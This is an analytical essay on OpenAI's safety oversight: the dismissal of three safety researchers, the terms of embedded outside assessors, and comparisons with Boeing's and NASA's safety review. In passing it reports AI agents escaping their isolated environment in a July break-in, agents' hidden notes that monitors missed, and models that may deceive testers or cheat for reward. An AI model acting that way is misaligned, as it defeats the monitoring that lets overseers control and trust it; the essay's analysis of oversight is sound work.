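The central disagreement is over whether Korbak and Balesni had permission to deal with outsiders as they did. The researchers acknowledge that the two did so extensively, but maintain that this was within their jobs. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidentiality but no settled rules for an investigation in which outsiders needed to see confidential material. In that case, both sides' descriptions of the rules would be partly true. The SSC could ask for Korbak's messages to METR and dated copies of the policies, which would clarify a good deal.

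Balesni's case should also be fairly easy for the directors to check. According to the letter, he was coordinating his work with board members and senior executives and understood that they supported it. The letter does not name them. A director who had discussed the work with him could tell the committee how much he had permission to share, although general support for a project does not amount to permission to share every document.

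Wang's case looks different from the other two because, by her account, it did not involve an outside organisation. She says she had permission to use the executive's email for recruiting and asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it. She could not remove it herself, and the IT department did not. She says the two inboxes appeared as one, so she opened a message without realising whose it was. If her account is complete, it is hard to see why OpenAI would call this a serious breach. But it is only her side, and the company may have evidence it has not disclosed.

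Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published its detailed report in late August. Korbak was therefore helping with work that his employer had authorised, which counts against a simple version of their claim. But OpenAI dismissed three people together for what seem to be three different sets of facts, and gave one short explanation for all of them. It may have good legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but outsiders still can't tell whether the penalty was fair.

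### What the letter asks for

The researchers do not ask for their jobs back. They make three recommendations.

1. *Keep the promise to embed outside auditors.* On 12 September, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.
2. *Preserve the monitorability of the most advanced models.* As long as companies rely on reading a model's reasoning to keep it safe, they should not adopt designs that make this harder. The letter quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called this kind of monitoring "fragile" and said it was getting worse.
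3. *Support open discussion between safety staff and outside experts.* OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that employees may raise concerns, and set out how they may work with external organisations.

The SSC has the most direct power over the second, because it could block the release of a model whose reasoning the monitors cannot follow. It has no comparable power to make employees feel safe, but it could press management to write down the rules, a modest and useful step that OpenAI could take without discussing the dismissals.

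### The three recipients

OpenAI does not appear to have published a description of the Mission Advisory Council. The letter groups it with the SSC and the SAG as bodies that "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The council's name suggests that it advises on the company's mission, but its members, its powers and whom it reports to are not public. It is easy to confuse with the Mission & Strategy Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and with OpenAI's mission alignment team, but no known evidence connects it with either. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team was a group of seven employees that OpenAI created in 2024 to promote its mission and later disbanded.

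It has not been established whether any of the three recipients replied to the letter or made inquiries, or whether OpenAI consulted the SSC before the dismissals. The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so all of this could have happened without outsiders knowing. According to the letter, nobody ever raised the allegation about the board-level memo with the people under suspicion. If the committee looked into it before the dismissals, it apparently did so without hearing from them.

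No published rule seems to require OpenAI to consult the committee before it dismisses safety staff. Banking supervisors expect a bank's board to approve the removal of its chief risk officer, because executives could otherwise dismiss the person whose job is to warn about them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were not that senior, and a committee that had to approve every dismissal on a safety team would be doing personnel work. But it could reasonably ask to be told before the company dismisses the main contact for an outside investigation, and to talk to him first.

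### Staff channels to the committee

Employees have a legally required reporting channel in addition to the anonymous hotline and the staff contacts that OpenAI promised the SSC in 2024. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. Read literally, "directors" means the company's directors, who do not include Kolter or Christiano. Kolter should still see the reports because he has a right to the same safety information as the directors.

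The same law forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger to their superiors, the attorney general or federal authorities, but it does not protect conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. An employee can therefore have much weaker protection for discussing a problem with the outsider investigating it than for telling a manager about it.

OpenAI says the three mishandled information. It has not accused them of saying anything to the SSC, and on its account an employee who took a concern to the committee would be doing something quite different. The company could also argue that confidentiality helps safety staff. Executives who expect documents to leak will show them to fewer people, and safety researchers may be among the first to lose access. OpenAI's statement that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust" is consistent with this argument.

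Employees don't know which conduct OpenAI punished. Korbak and colleagues write that if last month's normal behaviour now leads to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A cautious employee will then avoid some things that are allowed. This can happen even if every dismissal was justified. The dismissed researchers' prediction is plausible, but they are not neutral, and the evidence that it has come true comes from them. No survey of OpenAI's staff appears to be public.

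A small loss of candour matters most when few people know about a problem. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten employees know, and each has an independent 20% chance of telling the committee. The chance that it hears from at least one of them is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If fear halves each person's chance, that figure falls to 65%. If only two employees know, the same halving lowers it from 36% to 19%. The committee is therefore most likely to miss warnings like the one in May 2026, when a single team knew about the agents' notes.

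Employees have all read about the same dismissals, so many of them may stop raising concerns at the same time. The committee would then receive fewer complaints, as it would if OpenAI had become safer. Members who rely on management's briefings could not tell which had happened without speaking to staff themselves.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors are another source of evidence, because they don't depend on OpenAI for their careers. Anthropic was first to promise to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman followed on 12 September. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI misalignment, explained the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

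The July break-in happened long before any release, so testing a finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders cannot examine those procedures through a public product.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
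|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly during training | Findings go chiefly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
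| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December; a larger study intended for early 2027 |

Assessors can get unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and meetings with researchers, depending on what OpenAI and the assessor agree each study needs. This is far more than an outside tester normally sees. METR, for example, can search the training records of its chosen run for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. If it had been able to search the right run in May, it might well have found the agents' notes.

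The assessors' access is still not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models and selected tests, which it calls "not comparable" to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That seriously limits anyone checking what managers tell a review body. The best evidence in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was a Slack message from Jason Kwon, which these assessors would not have found.

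OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It also has a legitimate security reason to be careful about who sees its most capable models, particularly after July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The worst outcome he feared in his letter has not happened, since METR is still working with OpenAI, but he and his colleagues were right to expect narrower access.

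### Conversations with employees

Only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Von Arx. Apollo may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

This arrangement may work well for ordinary technical questions, but not for an employee who wants to report something a manager would prefer to keep quiet, because the company will know about the conversation before it happens. After the October dismissals, few employees are likely to take that risk. The assessors therefore do little to replace the candour the three researchers fear OpenAI has lost.

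Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The rule has a sensible purpose, since casual remarks may be wrong, but it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an awkward statement. Apollo's protection is that it can disclose a refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Conflicts of interest and publication

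OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which ordinarily restrict moves between an assessor and the company it has assessed. Such rules are useful because the field is so small. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and workspace. Goodfire may have the closest commercial ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work is more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment.

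Each assessor can publish, within limits. OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It has a similar right over Apollo's reports, but may not request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

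Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction matters more for the public. The prototype that carried out most of the July break-in was such a model. If Transluce found that a similar model was deceiving its testers, the public would not read about it in the report.

The SSC receives Transluce's complete findings without redactions. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and then to the committee alone if that fails. This is an improvement on 2022, when a director learned of the Indian test by chance. Transluce now has a written right to contact the committee, and the chief executive cannot edit what it sends.

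### Who chooses the evidence

Management has a large say in what these findings can cover, although it does not write them. OpenAI agreed on the subjects, and it decides which models and tests the assessors may see, whether to grant requests for more access, and whether to approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The list should help the committee decide where to look next, but it cannot reveal problems that nobody knew to ask about.

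GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disputes. Transluce's agreement does fairly well on escalation. The pilots fall short on continuity, because one lasts six weeks and another four months. A company that knows when assessors will leave can postpone risky work until then, and even an honest company may happen to start its most dangerous experiment a week after they leave.

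Transluce's published terms do not cover who may stop the pilot early. OpenAI controls the building, the devices and the models, so in practice the work needs its continued consent. If Transluce starts on time, its access ends in mid-January 2027, and the details of the follow-up are not final. OpenAI could therefore drop an unwelcome assessor by letting the access expire, without cancelling anything.

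The committee could get more independent evidence by choosing the assessors itself and deciding when their work ends, as audit committees do. The access clause in the 2025 memorandum with California may be broad enough to admit outside experts working for the committee. But if management objected, the Foundation's board would decide, and the committee would need support from at least some directors who also sit on the company's board.

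## Safety review at Boeing and NASA

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's shareholders alleged that no committee of its board was responsible for aircraft safety. NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry in February 2003, killing all seven of its crew. Investigators found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and most of their information. Outsiders have examined both organisations far more thoroughly than OpenAI's review bodies.

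### The duty to oversee in Delaware law

Boeing, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC are all Delaware corporations. Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for an honest decision that turns out badly, but they can hold directors liable for failing to oversee the company, under a doctrine that goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. A shareholder who sues has to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

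In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries had recalled its ice cream in 2015 after a contamination that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2019) links to three deaths. The facts in the complaint suggested that the directors had no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell pointed to its compliance with food regulations and its managers' regular reports on operations, but neither meant that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

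The ruling applied a long-standing minimum standard to a risk that could destroy the business. It was not a "sea change", according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Directors must try to put a reasonable reporting system in place, so a board with a mediocre system will usually meet the standard.

### The claims against Boeing's directors

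The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied this reasoning to aircraft. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee charged with aircraft safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule about what management had to report, so directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court let the claims against the directors proceed. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, place the decision in a series of recent cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a "corporate trauma" over product safety.

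At that stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling is not a finding that the directors acted in bad faith. The parties settled for $237.5 million before trial. The directors' insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf.

The shareholders could make detailed allegations because Delaware law lets them inspect some of a company's records before they sue. If the minutes of a board's meetings contain no discussion of safety, a court may infer that there was none. This gives boards a reason to discuss safety and record the discussion.

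A claim like this would be harder to bring against OpenAI's directors, because they have a safety committee, an expert chair and regular briefings. A plaintiff would probably have to show that the directors ignored warnings they knew about. Directors who never heard about the agents' message board in May 2026 could not have ignored it. The duty gives a board good reason to set up a reporting system, but much less reason to check whether the reports are complete.

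Delaware courts have also applied the duty mostly to companies that broke the law, and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. Food and aviation have detailed safety laws, while the laws on advanced AI are few and new. Finally, shareholders who sue on a company's behalf sue over the company's losses, so they would have little to recover if an AI model did great harm to other people but cost OpenAI little.

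### What Boeing's safety committee changed

Boeing acted before the ruling. From April to August 2019, a temporary board committee reviewed how the company designed aircraft, and that year the board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, received in February 2024, lists the changes that followed.

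Boeing's engineers now reported up to the chief engineer. A new product safety organisation reported to both him and the board's committee, which gave the directors a way to reach staff other than through the chief executive. The board added safety experience to its criteria for new directors and began consulting the committee about executives' performance on safety. In 2020 it also allowed the company to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised safety. On paper, these arrangements are stronger than those OpenAI has announced for its own committee.

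Congress had ordered the review after the crashes. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, conducted over 250 interviews and used seven surveys. It reported a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture.

| Boeing's change | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Speak Up, a confidential reporting portal (2019) | Employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers; the panel could not verify that anyone tracked those reports systematically |
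| Safety as a factor in executives' pay (from 2019) | Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022 |
| A formal safety management system, which the FAA accepted for the commercial aircraft business in 2020 | Many employees did not know its purpose or procedures, and some doubted it would last |
| More separation between design engineers and the staff who approve work on the FAA's behalf (2021) | Fewer opportunities for interference, but retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings |

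Managers who decided employees' pay and promotions could also end up investigating those employees' safety reports, which made some employees hesitate to report concerns. A confidential channel does little for employees who expect their own boss to handle the complaint. OpenAI's hotline could have the same weakness, depending on who reads the reports.

The panel's findings are better evidence about Boeing's workforce than about its directors. The panel assessed the board's role largely from the 2023 proxy statement, which the company writes for its shareholders and which could not show what the committee asked in its meetings. The interviews are also limited as evidence, because some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought employees regarded the exercise as an audit.

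Before the panel had finished, an accident exposed the gap more publicly. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, found in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that four bolts had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets, without creating the required record, and somebody closed it the next day. None of the technicians trained for the job was on shift. Because there was no record of the work, no inspector checked it.

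Boeing had an inspection that would probably have found the missing bolts, but it didn't happen because it depended on workers recording the work they had done, and they hadn't. The joint deployment safety board similarly depended on the people testing a model to submit it for review, and in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without doing so.

The NTSB also concluded that Boeing's safety management system, which the FAA had accepted in 2020, had been inadequate during the two years before the accident. The FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with recording the removal of parts. It is unclear why the board's committee did not press harder on this known and recurring problem. The NTSB's summary does not mention the committee, and the directors may never have heard of the problem.

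One accident does not prove that the committee achieved nothing. It was less than five years old at the time, many experienced staff had left during the pandemic, and Boeing might have done worse without it. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. By June 2025 both Boeing and the FAA had improved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025), though NTSB officials thought both still needed to identify manufacturing risks better. But in its first four years the committee seems to have changed Boeing's formal structure much more than daily work on the factory floor.

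### Why NASA's safety staff were silent

During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers were then expected to show that the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticises NASA for reversing the burden of proof, because managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe. Safety staff attended the important meetings but said very little.

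The investigators traced the safety staff's silence partly to money. Shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's space centres, so the safety staff were checking the people who paid for their jobs. A programme's budget also affected how much safety work it could buy. At the Johnson Space Center, one official worked for the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA's headquarters at once. Before each launch he organised a safety assessment that partly covered his own activities.

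NASA's safety organisation also could not do detailed analysis of its own, so its staff could either approve the programme's work or argue in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but, as Aghion and Tirole would have predicted, this formal authority was of little use to people who could not tell whether there was a problem.

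The programme also controlled exceptions to its own rules. NASA's list of critical parts had 4,222 entries for failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. When engineers could not redesign or replace such a part, the programme could issue a waiver, formal permission to fly anyway. It had issued waivers for 3,233 of these entries, about three quarters, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

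Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers treated it as a maintenance problem because every shuttle it hit had landed safely. Those landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even if foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would be a 37% chance of a hundred flights without a loss (0.99¹⁰⁰).

NASA had received correct advice about these problems for seventeen years before Columbia's final flight in 2003, but had changed very little. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but left the authority and most of the money elsewhere. Government auditors objected to the funding in 1990, and an internal team found in 1999 that the safety organisation was still not independent enough. In 2002 a task force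 proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any launch.

### The technical authority and what NASA did with it

The Columbia investigators recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

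Their model was the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In its reactor and submarine safety programmes, the engineers who own the technical requirements are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The head of the reactor programme serves at least eight years. (OpenAI's 2023 rules rotated the Safety Advisory Group's membership every year.)

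The investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies US Air Force rockets before launch and has about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Some of that difference may come from the rockets themselves or from the money the Air Force spent on them, rather than from the independent review.

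The investigators did not think more reviewers would always help. Extra layers of protection make an organisation more complicated, and at NASA overlapping safety jobs had left nobody responsible for the total risk. OpenAI has published little about how its review bodies fit together, and it could easily develop the same problem.

To make sure NASA followed through this time, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again, and annual reports to Congress afterwards. NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center to do the independent testing and analysis that the old safety staff had been unable to do. It also placed an Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office. According to SpaceRef, the task group that checked NASA's preparations for returning to flight thought this met the intent of the recommendations,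 because the shuttle programme's managers no longer directly controlled the technical requirements. NASA later split the role into separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" on launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried that foam could still break off parts of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could have waited on the International Space Station for rescue. Discovery launched in July and returned safely. Shuttles had also returned safely after some earlier foam strikes, so this does not prove that the decision was right.

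The reform had taken control of technical requirements away from the shuttle programme, but Griffin, the head of NASA, could still launch over his experts' objections. But the two men objected in a formal review, the public learned of their objections before the launch, and Griffin had to explain his decision. When OpenAI's leadership overrules the Safety Advisory Group, its employees may be able to find out, but the public has no comparable way of finding out.

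### What carries over to OpenAI

The lesson about money and evidence applies to OpenAI almost unchanged. Its Safety and Security Committee has no announced staff or budget, and in this respect resembles NASA's safety organisation. The remedy of secure funding and independent analysis is not specific to spacecraft.

A technical authority at OpenAI would have to answer at least in part to the committee, as Boeing's product safety organisation did after 2019. Copying NASA's reporting line would be a mistake. The Columbia investigators worried mainly about pressure from the shuttle programme, so moving the authority up to headquarters made sense. At OpenAI, two of the disputes over approvals concerned what the chief executive himself had told people, and an authority that reported to him would not be independent of him, even if it were independent of the product teams.

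Boeing also had a regulator, the FAA, that could ground its planes without the board's consent and kept the 737 MAX out of service in the United States for about twenty months. No American agency has to approve an OpenAI model before release, and the conditions that two attorneys general set in 2025 leave that judgement to OpenAI's own committee. Internal review therefore matters more at OpenAI than at Boeing, because there are fewer outside checks if it fails.

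Boeing has a regulator, the FAA, but Boeing itself pays the more than 1,000 employees who inspect and approve work on the agency's behalf. The outside assessors who began working inside OpenAI in late 2026 are in a better position in this respect.

Boeing and NASA learned mostly from accidents, and OpenAI cannot count on doing the same. When the Boeing door plug came off in flight, everyone on board knew, and federal investigators recovered it from a Portland neighbourhood and could tell that its bolts had been missing before it came off. An AI model that deceives its testers may leave no such evidence, and no agency investigates AI accidents as the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. After the July 2026 break-in, METR and Redwood Research could investigate inside OpenAI only because the company let them. Waiting for an accident to expose a weak review body would also be unacceptable if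 the worst AI accidents are as bad as those OpenAI considers in its own framework.

Control of waivers is the hardest of these proposals to apply to OpenAI. The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris from the tank to hit the orbiter, so every foam strike clearly violated a written requirement. OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risk is much vaguer. Management could nearly always argue that a model complied, so a body with the sole power to waive the rule would have little to do. AI developers do not yet know how to write requirements as exact as those for a fuel tank, and falsely precise requirements could be worse than relying on honest judgement.

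Some of OpenAI's rules could be just as definite, however, because they concern how staff work rather than how a model behaves. One rule could require monitors on every test of a dangerous ability, and another could require that a run stay stopped after agents escape their isolated environment. An independent authority could control these rules and decide on every exception. OpenAI would then have needed the authority's approval to run the cyberattack test without monitors in the summer of 2026, and again to restart it on 7 July.
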